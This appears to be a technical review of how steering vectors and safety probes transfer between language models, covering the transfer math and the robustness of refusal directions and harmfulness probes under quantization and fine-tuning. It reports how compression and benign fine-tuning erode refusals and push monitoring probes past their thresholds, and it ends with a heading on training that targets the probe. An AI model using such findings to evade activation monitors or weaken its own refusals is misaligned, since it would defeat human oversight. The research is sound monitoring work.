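A calibration estimates butter's moisture content from its spectrum, and editing the spectrum would not change the moisture. A probe likewise only reads a model's activations, whereas steering changes them, and the later layers compute with the result. Steering vectors and probes therefore need different transfer rules.

Suppose that each target activation is a fixed matrix M times the source activation, plus a constant c. With activations written as columns,

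x_target = M x_source + c

Adding a steering vector v to the source activation changes the matching target activation from Mx + c to M(x + v) + c. The difference is Mv, so the steering vector for the target is

v′ = Mv

The constant cancels because it appears in both activations.

A probe w must give the same score in both models. If M has an inverse, then x_source = M⁻¹(x_target − c), and

w · x_source = (M⁻¹)ᵀw · x_target − constant

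The probe for the target is therefore

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw

This is the inverse transpose of M times w. The remaining constant shifts every score equally, so it only changes the threshold.

For example, let M = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and let the steering vector v and the probe w both be (1, 1). The steering vector becomes (2, 0.5) and the probe becomes (0.5, 2). Their cosine similarity is 2 / 4.25 = 0.47, so vectors that were identical in the source model are about 62 degrees apart in the target. Their dot product is still 2, so adding the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount in both models.

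Transferring a probe with the wrong rule can reverse its ranking of texts. The source probe (1, 1) scores the activations (3, 1) and (1, 4) as 4 and 5. With c = 0, these activations become (6, 0.5) and (2, 2) in the target, where the correct probe, (0.5, 2), again gives 4 and 5. The probe (2, 0.5) gives 12.25 and 5, so the first text now scores higher.

Chemists already use the probe rule. In the moisture example, multiplying the old weights, (20, −5), by the inverse transpose of the matrix for the change between instruments gives the second instrument's weights, Fb = (25, −10). The steering rule would give (15, −5), which puts sample C at 8.4% moisture instead of 13%.

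A difference of means can serve as both a steering vector and a probe in the source model, but it may have to become two separate vectors in the target, one for each use. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, compared with 86–91% under the probe rule.

If M is a rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, so (M⁻¹)ᵀ = M and the two rules agree. They also agree for the shuffles and sign flips that Sweeney studied. If M also stretches every direction equally, the two rules give vectors that differ only in length. The rules give different directions only when M stretches some directions more than others.

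When the two models have different widths, M has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit a second map from the target back to the source and use its transpose to transfer the probe. Chen and colleagues train both maps together, with a penalty for failing to undo each other. They also apply the rules to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation into many features, few of them active at once, and then rebuild it. To move an autoencoder from a small model to a large one, they combine the weights that break up activations with the map from large to small, and the weights that rebuild them with the map from small to large.

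### What a rotation costs an unchanged vector

The simplest option is to skip the map and copy the old vector. If the direction has turned by an angle t, a copied vector of length 1 pushes by cos t along the new direction and by sin t at right angles to it. Dividing the steering strength by cos t restores the intended push but also increases the unintended one.

| Angle | Push along the new direction | Push off it | Strength needed to restore the push | Push off the new direction at that strength |
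|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

When the steering vector is 30 degrees from the new direction, its unintended component, perpendicular to that direction, is half the vector's length. At 60 degrees, restoring the effect takes twice the strength, and the unintended component is larger than the intended one.

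Steering directions transfer much worse between unrelated models. McCann's separately trained Pythia models have 512 coordinates and appear to differ by a random rotation. A vector copied unchanged from one to another would typically have only about 1/√512, or 4%, of its length along the matching direction in the new model, and that small part is as likely to point backward as forward.

The cosine gives only a rough prediction of the behavioural effect. Sadeghi and Becker tested it inside single models by comparing 14 directions, including a probe and the difference of means, at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Predictions based on the cosines and these strengths matched the shape of the measured effects, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but sometimes got their size wrong. For one direction in Qwen, the predicted effect on sentiment was 1.19 times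 that of the difference of means, but the measured effect was 1.51 times. The part of a vector at right angles to the difference of means can therefore also contribute to steering.

A copied probe may appear to suffer less than a copied steering vector. If the activations in each class spread equally in all directions, a rotation by t multiplies d′ by cos t. For bell-shaped score distributions with equal spread,

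AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with a d′ of 3 has an AUROC of 0.98. After a rotation of 30 degrees, d′ falls to 2.6, but the AUROC is still 0.97. At 60 degrees they are 1.5 and 0.86. Real activations spread unevenly, so the actual loss can be smaller or larger.

The angle between two directions depends on the units of each coordinate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares directions after dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation for each coordinate. The directions (4, 3) and (3, 4) are 16 degrees apart, but if the second coordinate has ten times the standard deviation of the first, this rescaling reduces the angle to about 3 degrees. The table above applies to angles between unscaled directions, because steering adds the vector to the unscaled activation.

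### The behaviour itself can change

A sample's protein or moisture content does not depend on the spectrometer. Serva and colleagues measured the moisture in butter by heating it at about 105 °C until its weight stopped changing, and used the result as the correct value for all four instruments. Some labels for texts, such as whether a restaurant review is positive, similarly do not depend on which model processes the text.

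Other labels describe the model, such as whether it can answer a question correctly. Sadeghi and Becker gave three models 4,000 factual questions and labeled a question "unknown" for a model if none of its six answers was correct. These labels agreed only moderately between models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A probe could therefore reproduce the source model's scores exactly and still be wrong about which questions the target can answer.

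The refusal direction involves properties of both the requests and the model. The labels "harmful" and "harmless" describe the requests, so they can serve as reference values for any model. The tendency to refuse is a property of the model, and developers can change it by training a successor to refuse different requests than its predecessor did.

Adjusting a probe until its scores match the source model's refusals would hide any change in refusal behavior between the source and target models. A chemist can check a doubtful reading by analyzing the sample again in the laboratory. For refusal, the equivalent is to run the target model without steering and use its responses as the reference values.

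## Does a steering direction survive quantization?

A steering direction usually survives quantization. Researchers have mostly tested models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. In models of this size, the directions for sentiment, reasoning length, toxicity and refusal barely turn at 8 bits and turn by less than 20 degrees at 4 bits. In two small 4-bit models, reusing the original model's vector worked about as well as fitting a new one. The model's behaviour without steering is less stable. Some 4-bit models refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original, although their refusal direction has hardly moved.

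### Why rounding weights moves activations

*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes a common 8-bit scheme. It takes the largest weight in each row of a matrix, divides it by 127 to get a step size, and rounds every weight in the row to a whole number of steps. A 4-bit version of the same scheme has only 7 steps on each side of zero. Suppose a row has three weights and every input is 1, so that the output is the sum of the weights:

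| Precision | Step | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.889, −0.300, 0.200 | 0.789 |
| 8 bits | 0.007 | 0.889, −0.301, 0.203 | 0.791 |
| 4 bits | 0.127 | 0.889, −0.254, 0.254 | 0.889 |

The largest weight sets the step for the whole row, so rounding changes small weights the most relative to their size. NF4 spaces its levels unevenly to reduce these errors. Two other popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose a rounding that does less damage.

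Each quantized layer adds its slightly wrong result to the residual stream, which later layers take as input. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov measured the total effect in two models with about 2 billion parameters. NF4 quantization moved a text's average activation by 7–11% of the activation's norm, and INT8 moved it by 2–3%.

Much of this error can cancel in a difference of means. If rounding moves the harmless mean by e₁ and the harmful mean by e₂, the new direction is

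r′ = r + (e₂ − e₁)

If quantization adds the same error to both classes' activations, the direction doesn't change. But the error can still shift a probe's scores past the old threshold, as in the opening section's example, or change the model's behaviour.

Ordinary benchmarks run the model without steering, so they cannot show whether steering still works after quantization, whether it needs a different strength, or whether it now reduces the model's ability more. Some benchmarks miss this loss of ability even when steering is on. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade first planned to measure ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored from a single pass through the model. They steered only the last token position, so the vector acted once per question, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they steered all positions, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched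 to GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model solves in writing, with the vector acting at every new token.

### Comparing models at the same effect

Bhandari and Wade tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B in FP16, INT8 and NF4. They steered each model at one layer about halfway through, towards positive or negative sentiment or towards longer or shorter reasoning. They used Gemma only in the length experiment, because it needed steering strengths about ten times as large as the other models did.

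Equal strengths can have unequal effects in two models, so they used a matched-effect comparison:

1. At each precision, compute a steering vector from the same pairs of contrasting texts.
2. Apply the vector at a range of strengths and measure the behaviour at each one.
3. Find the largest effect in the FP16 model and set the target halfway between it and the unsteered behaviour. If reaching the target costs the FP16 model 10 points of accuracy or more, lower the target to 40% of the way, then to 30%.
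4. For each precision, find the strength that produces the target effect.
5. Subtract the accuracy at that strength from the accuracy without steering. The result is the cost of steering.
6. Subtract the FP16 model's cost from the quantized model's cost.

Suppose steering can raise the share of positive replies in the FP16 model from 40% to 80%, so the target is the midpoint, 60%. The FP16 model reaches 60% at a strength of 4, and its accuracy falls 3 points, from 86% to 83%. The NF4 model needs a strength of 5, and its accuracy falls 4 points, from 84% to 80%. Comparing both models at a strength of 4 would have understated the NF4 model's loss of accuracy, because the vector would also have had less effect on its replies.

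The table shows the results for sentiment in percentage points, with 90% intervals. A negative number means steering reduced accuracy less in the quantized model. The unsteered accuracies come from the length experiment.

| Model | Unsteered accuracy (FP16 / INT8 / NF4) | Extra cost of steering, INT8 | Extra cost of steering, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 / 90.6 / 87.7 | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
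| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 / 87.4 / 84.2 | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5 / 48.0 / 36.5 | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.7 / 82.4 / 76.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Three models pooled | – | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

Bhandari and Wade had decided in advance to claim equivalence if the whole interval for the difference lay within 3 points of zero. The pooled INT8 result meets that standard and the NF4 result is inconclusive. Both results are provisional because the paper reports three of the 12 planned combinations of model and behaviour.

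Steering seems to lower Mistral's accuracy less under NF4, but quantization had already lowered it by 18 points before any steering, so there was less accuracy left to lose. For this model, the choice of precision affected accuracy far more than steering did. A comparison of accuracy drops therefore needs to include the unsteered accuracies.

The strength needed for the same effect on sentiment ranged from 0.74 to 1.12 times the FP16 strength, with no consistent trend. Moving a vector to a quantized model will therefore probably require retuning the strength, even if the direction still works.

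### Where steering breaks down

Reasoning length behaved differently from sentiment. As the steering strength increased, Qwen's typical answer grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens. Beyond a certain strength, answers ran on towards the limit of 2,048 tokens, and then none of them ended properly. When steered in the other direction, the models shortened their answers by only 12–30% before they abruptly produced nothing.

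Qwen worked normally at steering strengths between −40 and 40 and Gemma between −200 and 200, but Mistral only between −4 and 4. Much of this difference reflects the size of the activations, whose average length at the steered layer was about 10 in Mistral and 403 in Gemma. The same vector therefore disturbs Mistral's activations much more. Quantization left these ranges roughly unchanged.

The breakdown also distorted the matched-effect method. When every answer failed, the recorded length was zero. In three models, this was a larger change from the normal length than any real effect of steering, so the method set its target partway towards total failure. Bhandari and Wade fixed this by excluding any strength at which more than 10% of answers failed. The same precaution makes sense for any behaviour whose score drops to a fixed minimum when the model breaks down.

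### How far the direction turned

The vectors from the FP16 and INT8 models had cosine similarities of 0.989–0.998. For FP16 and NF4, the similarities were 0.945–0.990, with Llama lowest and Gemma highest. Both vectors in each comparison came from the same texts, so different prompts cannot explain the gap.

Even the lowest value, 0.945, corresponds to an angle of only 19 degrees, so a copied vector should keep most of its effect. Bhandari and Wade always steered a model with a vector from that same model and left tests of copied vectors to later work.

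### Copying the vector instead of refitting it

Makarov did test copying a steering direction on the base models Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. He computed the difference of means from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, steered the middle layer away from toxicity, and had each model continue 3,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. A classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1.

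He also tested a method that sorts the activations of toxic text into clusters and gives each cluster its own steering vector. Each token receives a mixture of these vectors, with more weight on the nearest clusters. If cluster i holds a share pᵢ of the toxic data and has the vector Dᵢ, then

p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + pₖDₖ = r

where r is the ordinary difference of means. So when the mixture stays close to the cluster shares, the clustered method pushes almost exactly as the single vector does, and quantization should move both about equally. It did. Refitting on the NF4 model moved the difference of means and the average push of such clustered methods by 11–13% of their length. With INT8 the shift was 2–3%.

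A perpendicular change 12% as long as a vector turns it by about 7 degrees, giving a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the original. Makarov measured cosine similarities of 0.993–0.996 for one version of the difference of means under NF4 and at least 0.9998 under INT8.

To judge whether a shift of 11–13% is large, he refitted the methods at full precision on random samples of 80% of the data. NF4 moved the push two to four times as far as this resampling did. But an 80% sample shares most of its data with the full set, so resampling understates how much the push would change with a fresh set of comments. For an average of N points with variance v, the difference between the mean of an 80% sample and the full mean has variance 0.25v/N. The difference between the means of two independent sets has variance 2v/N, which is eight times as large. Vectors from two fresh sets would therefore be about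 √8 = 2.8 times as far apart as vectors from an 80% sample and the full set. The NF4 shift was thus 0.7 to 1.5 times what new data alone would cause.

Makarov then steered the NF4 models with both copied and refitted directions. For the difference of means and two clustered methods, toxicity did not differ significantly between the two in any of 18 comparisons. This does not prove that copying and refitting are equal, but the 95% intervals limit the toxicity added by copying to at most 14% of what remains after difference-of-means steering at full precision.

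That is very little in absolute terms. At a strength of 3, the difference of means cut the average toxicity score from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite. Fourteen percent of the remaining score is about 0.004 on Gemma and 0.007 on Granite.

The exception was a clustered method that ignores cluster sizes. Its refitted version left significantly more toxicity than the copied one in four of six comparisons. This method's push changes a lot with any refit, even at full precision, and Makarov refitted it only once, so the result may be specific to that fit.

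This is good evidence that a toxicity vector still works when copied to an NF4 model of this size, but weaker evidence for other behaviours. The main toxicity classifier was trained on the same kind of comments as the vectors, which could make steering look more effective than it is, though this should affect copied and refitted vectors alike.

### Frozen probes

Copied probes have been tested more widely than copied steering vectors. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and the unsafe prompts in a refusal test. Duan then applied the probes unchanged to quantized copies of the same models, at six layers.

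| Quantization | Models | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | Gemma and Qwen | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Qwen | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | Qwen | −0.006 | 0.8% |

All 840 combinations of probe and quantized model had an AUROC of at least 0.70, the minimum Duan had set for a useful probe. A probe's decision threshold may still need adjusting after quantization, because AUROC does not depend on that threshold.

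Smaller models may be more sensitive. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a more visible loss on Qwen2.5-3B, especially under NF4, but mostly in one layer. Checking a probe at several layers would reveal a loss concentrated in one of them.

### The refusal direction in compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared quantization with pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. They compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways and searched for the refusal direction again in each compressed model. A single direction still controlled refusal in all of them.

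The refitted directions in the INT8 and AWQ models had cosine similarities of 0.99 or more with the original direction, and the best layer and token position stayed the same. After pruning, the similarities were between 0.34 and 0.90. The search usually picked a new layer or token position after pruning, so part of that drop comes from comparing directions at different places in the model. The one pruned model that kept the original layer and position had the highest similarity, 0.90.

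Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal direction. Their own evidence is incomplete because they measured refusals after compression only in the pruned models and relied on earlier work for the quantized ones. They also do not give the number of bits for AWQ, so the result may not apply at 4 bits.

### Refusal can change while its direction stays put

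Later work casts doubt on that explanation. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured text quality and refusal in six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The quantized copies included 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions and a range of files in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, which runs models on personal computers. The number after the Q in a GGUF format's name is roughly the number of bits per weight.

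| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 |

These figures use labels from a language-model judge. Nine copies lost between 12 and 68 points on Kadadekar's main measure of refusal, while their text quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies. Yet the refusal direction in every AWQ and GPTQ copy had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, and the similarity did not distinguish the copies that had lost refusals from the others.

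The two findings are compatible because the refusal direction can keep its angle while the activations for harmful and harmless requests shift together, or while later layers change. A refusal vector could therefore still steer a quantized model that has become much less likely to refuse on its own.

### Is it the amount of rounding or the exact errors?

Different 4-bit copies of a model contain different rounding errors. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated whether any disturbance of the same size would change refusal in the same way. He began with three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found significant changes in two, in opposite directions:

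- Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that had already been started for it. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with prompts written to get around its refusals. The rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It had not become better at recognizing harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

Individual answers are unreliable evidence of such changes. The 8-bit copies showed no significant change in overall rates, but the judge's label still changed on 3–10% of the prompts in the test with started replies. Kaya therefore compared rates over hundreds of prompts and used the 8-bit copies as a baseline.

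If W is an original weight matrix and Q(W) its 4-bit version, the rounding error is

E = Q(W) − W

Kaya built models with altered versions of this error. In some he reversed it, giving weights of W − E. In others he shuffled it within small groups of weights, replaced it with random noise of the same size, halved it, or doubled it.

| Change to the weights | Qwen: harmful replies (points) | Llama: compliance (points) |
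|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit model | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The changes grew as the real error grew and tended to reverse when the error was reversed, while the effects of the random versions averaged close to zero. So the specific pattern of rounding largely determined the direction of each change. The effects of the random versions still varied widely, from −7.3 to +6.5 points on Llama, and six versions give only a rough idea of what a typical disturbance does.

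A result for one 4-bit copy of a model may not hold for another 4-bit copy, which would explain why audits of quantized models disagree. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen but not the one in Llama, and Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model.

Kaya also measured the quantized models' activations along the original refusal direction, which makes it a frozen direction in the sense used here. He took the measurement just before each model began or continued its reply. This projection fell in 4-bit Qwen and rose slightly in 4-bit Llama, as their behaviour would suggest.

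Across all the versions, however, the projection tracked behaviour only weakly. Its correlation with compliance was −0.44 over 15 versions of Qwen, which was not significant, and −0.54 over 14 versions of Llama. The projection of 4-bit Qwen fell by 1.42 on the prompts where its behaviour did not change significantly, but by only 0.80 in the test where its behaviour did. The Llama model with double the error changed its behaviour most, but its projection moved in the opposite direction to the one expected. A drop in the average projection is therefore a reason to test refusals again, though they are worth testing even if the projection has not changed.

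### Compressed caches, lower precision and larger models

Many systems also compress the key–value cache, in which a model stores the results of its attention steps for earlier tokens. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded only this cache, not the weights, in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only 3%.

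How far a model could be quantized before it lost many refusals varied by model. Qwen-2.5-7B lost many at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all of them at 3 bits and lost 92% at 2 bits. Even the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98% at 2 bits.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between perplexity and refusal to the few dimensions that refusal depends on. Perplexity reflects the whole activation. If the refusal dimensions carry only a fraction c of the average energy per dimension, then

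signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = c × signal-to-noise ratio overall

With c = 0.01, the same rounding noise is a hundred times as large relative to the refusal signal. The argument assumes that refusal has this little energy and that the noise is evenly spread.

A compressed cache could also interfere with steering. A vector added at one layer changes the keys and values that later layers store, and the cache then rounds them. None of these experiments measured how well a copied steering vector works with a compressed cache or with activations rounded to 4 bits. Duan's test of 8-bit activations covered only probes.

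None of these researchers ran the most direct test of the refusal vector, which would be to take it from a full-precision model, add it to a copy at 4 bits or below, and compare it with a refitted one. The small angles at 4 bits suggest that the copied vector would work. Kadadekar did not measure the angle for the 2-bit and 3-bit GGUF files, where refusal changed by up to 16 points. Makarov compared copying with refitting only in models of up to about 2 billion parameters, and the matched-effect results stop at 9 billion.

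## Does the refusal direction survive fine-tuning?

The refusal direction only partly survives fine-tuning. When fine-tuning makes a model comply with more harmful requests, the model's activations usually still separate those requests from harmless ones. A probe trained on the original model can often still tell them apart, but its accuracy depends on its threshold and the token it is applied to. There is much less evidence on whether the original model's refusal vector can still make the fine-tuned model refuse.

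### Why harmless training data can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it refused. After they fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, it began to list steps. When they instead gave it the same amount of training on school math problems from GSM8K, it still refused.

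The fine-tuned model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might distinguish them as well as before but refuse less often. The refusal rate can't show which has happened, but the repair depends on it. The model must relearn the distinction if it has lost it, and otherwise only needs to relearn to refuse the requests it recognizes as harmful.

A model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and yet refuse less, because harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by steering. Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the request. *HARC* (2026) describes a later fine-tuning method that couples the two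 directions to improve safety.

A chat model's input ends with the user's request, followed by a few template tokens that open the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal at the request's last token and the refusal signal at the template's last token, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

### An experiment with 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues looked for both signals in eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using three random seeds per dataset. They also fine-tuned two of the models in full on three of the datasets. A language-model judge then labeled each model's answers to 288 harmful requests, and a second judge checked the labels. Cao and colleagues classed refusal as weakened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, because their compliance with harmful requests rose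 by at least 10 percentage points.

Datasets of general instructions weakened refusal the most. In seven of the eight models (the eighth is a mixture of experts), Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA fine-tunes, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. Math problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect, although the math problems raised compliance by 23–35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Fine-tunes of the same model on the same dataset differed by up to 26 points between random seeds, so the result of a refusal test on one copy may not hold for another.

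### At the end of the request, the old probe still works

For each original model, Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer, both at the request's last token and at the template's last token. They froze the probes, applied them to the fine-tuned models and measured retention:

retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model

A retention of 1 means that the old probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before.

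At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models. The old threshold still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly, even for a Ministral-8B fine-tune that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Retention at this token was barely correlated with the rise in compliance (rank correlation 0.16).

Where refusal weakened, the activations typically moved by about half the distance between the original class means, but the separation between the classes along the probe's direction stayed intact. A large change in activations therefore does not by itself show that a frozen probe has failed.

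### At the end of the template, the signal weakens with refusal

At the template's last token, the same kind of probe kept a median of 87% of its separation where the model kept refusing, but only 38% where refusal weakened. Where refusal weakened, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. The threshold never flagged a harmless request, because only the scores of harmful requests had drifted. On a scale where the original harmless mean is 0 and the harmful mean is 1, the bank robbery request's score fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, but was still 1.01 after training on the math problems.

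The probe still ranked almost every harmful request above the harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the class means typically shrank to 0.53 of its old size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. An invented example with normally distributed scores shows how the probe could miss so many harmful requests despite the high AUROC. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 8, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 4. After the same changes, the harmful mean falls to 4.24, and if only the harmful scores spread out, their standard deviation rises to 1.54. About 44% of harmful requests now score below 4, yet the AUROC is still 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 1.64, which 5% of harmless requests exceed, would reduce the misses to about 5%.

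The more separation a model lost, the more its compliance tended to rise. Across all 138 models, retention at the template's last token had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in compliance. Within single models, the correlation ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. Individual requests showed the same pattern. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with scored a median of 0.39 at this token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the request's last token, the requests it complied with still scored 0.95.

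The change appears early in training. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 by step 25 of 200. By then, compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

Fine-tuning trains the model on answers, and the answer starts at this token, so some change here is expected. To see how much of the loss is specific to harmfulness, Cao and colleagues also froze a probe for an unrelated property, whether a request is longer than usual. Its retention at the template's last token was 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where refusal weakened. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs this position in general, but retention of the harmfulness signal differs much more between the two groups.

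The table gives median retention for this control and several other checks.

| Probe or direction | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Frozen difference of means | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Refitted probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
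| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe, matched safe and unsafe prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the probe recovered about half of the separation lost at the template's last token. That half had moved to a different direction, but even a new linear probe could not recover the rest. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with matched wording, much less separation was lost at this token.

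These measurements show that the signal and the refusals weaken together, but not whether one causes the other. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim because they read the activations without changing them.

### Why the token matters for reusing a direction

The refusal direction usually comes from the token position that fine-tuning disturbs most. In most of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, the best template token for extracting it was the last one. The difference of means from this token kept 0.43 of its separation when it was frozen and applied to the fine-tunes with weakened refusal. The same calculation at the request's last token gives the harmfulness direction, which kept all of its separation. Anyone who reuses a stored vector therefore needs to know which token it came from.

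For monitoring, the request's last token looks like the safer choice after fine-tuning, but it has a weakness of its own. Cao and colleagues tried the original models' probes, with their original thresholds, on requests from sources the probes had never seen:

| Token | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests written to look harmful, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Request's last token | 27–51% | 1–6% |
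| Template's last token | 97–99% | 47–83% |

Even before fine-tuning, the probe at the request's last token missed 49–73% of the unfamiliar harmful requests, depending on the model. High retention only means that a probe works about as well after fine-tuning as before, so this one would still need a new threshold for new kinds of requests. The probe at the template's last token caught nearly all of the unfamiliar harmful requests, but it also flagged many harmless requests of a kind that chat models tend to refuse. Its score behaves more like a measure of how likely the model is to refuse than of how harmful the request is.

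The template's last token can therefore be used to rank several fine-tunes of one model by how much their refusal weakened, without generating or judging any answers. The numbers can't be compared between models, though. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57–0.76 of its separation while compliance rose by 11 to 20 points, whereas five fine-tunes of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42–0.50 although compliance rose by at most 8 points.

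### How much of the surviving signal is about harm?

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones by their vocabulary, without detecting harm itself. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that word frequencies alone separate AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, from Alpaca's instructions with an AUROC of 0.992. Cao and colleagues drew most of their harmful requests from AdvBench and their harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, so some of the near-perfect separation in their experiment probably reflects the sources of the requests. They acknowledge this problem, which makes the results on other sources important. On those sources, retention at the request's last token fell to 0.84 where refusal weakened, still well above the 0.46 at the template's last token.

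Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by taking both kinds of prompt from one dataset. They fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on small sets of harmful examples, which nearly eliminated refusal. They read the models' activations only at the final token of the input, which is also the end of the template.

A frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.75–0.995 after this training, depending on the model and layer. These figures are optimistic because Lee and colleagues tested the probe on the same prompts they had fitted it to. They tried new prompts only on Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.82–0.94 and a baseline using word frequencies reached 0.81.

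Safety training also adds little to the surviving signal. Probes fitted on three base models, which had no safety training, separated the same prompts with an AUROC of 0.91–0.94, compared with 0.95–0.98 for their chat versions. If the distinction comes mostly from pretraining, it is less surprising that a short fine-tuning run leaves it in place.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

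Lee and colleagues agree with Cao and colleagues that fine-tuning degrades a frozen probe's threshold more than its ranking when the probe reads the template's last token. After the harmful fine-tuning, the old threshold was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 combinations of model, layer and seed (chance is 50%). Accuracy was lowest where the probe's scores had moved furthest from their old average.

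The two kinds of training seem to shift the scores differently. In the harmless fine-tunes, the scores of harmful requests drifted but those of harmless requests did not. Lee and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as shifting the whole distribution past the old threshold, much like the shift of (2, 2) in the opening section's example.

Both kinds of shift require a new threshold. Lee and colleagues set one using only harmless prompts, which they ran through the fine-tuned model, choosing the score that only 5% of them exceeded. This raised average accuracy on new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B from 60% to 71%, with 4–9% false alarms. The gain was modest, and the new threshold was worse than the old one in some combinations of layer and seed. The method works well only if few harmful prompts score as low as harmless ones, as in the invented example above.

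### When training targets the probe itself

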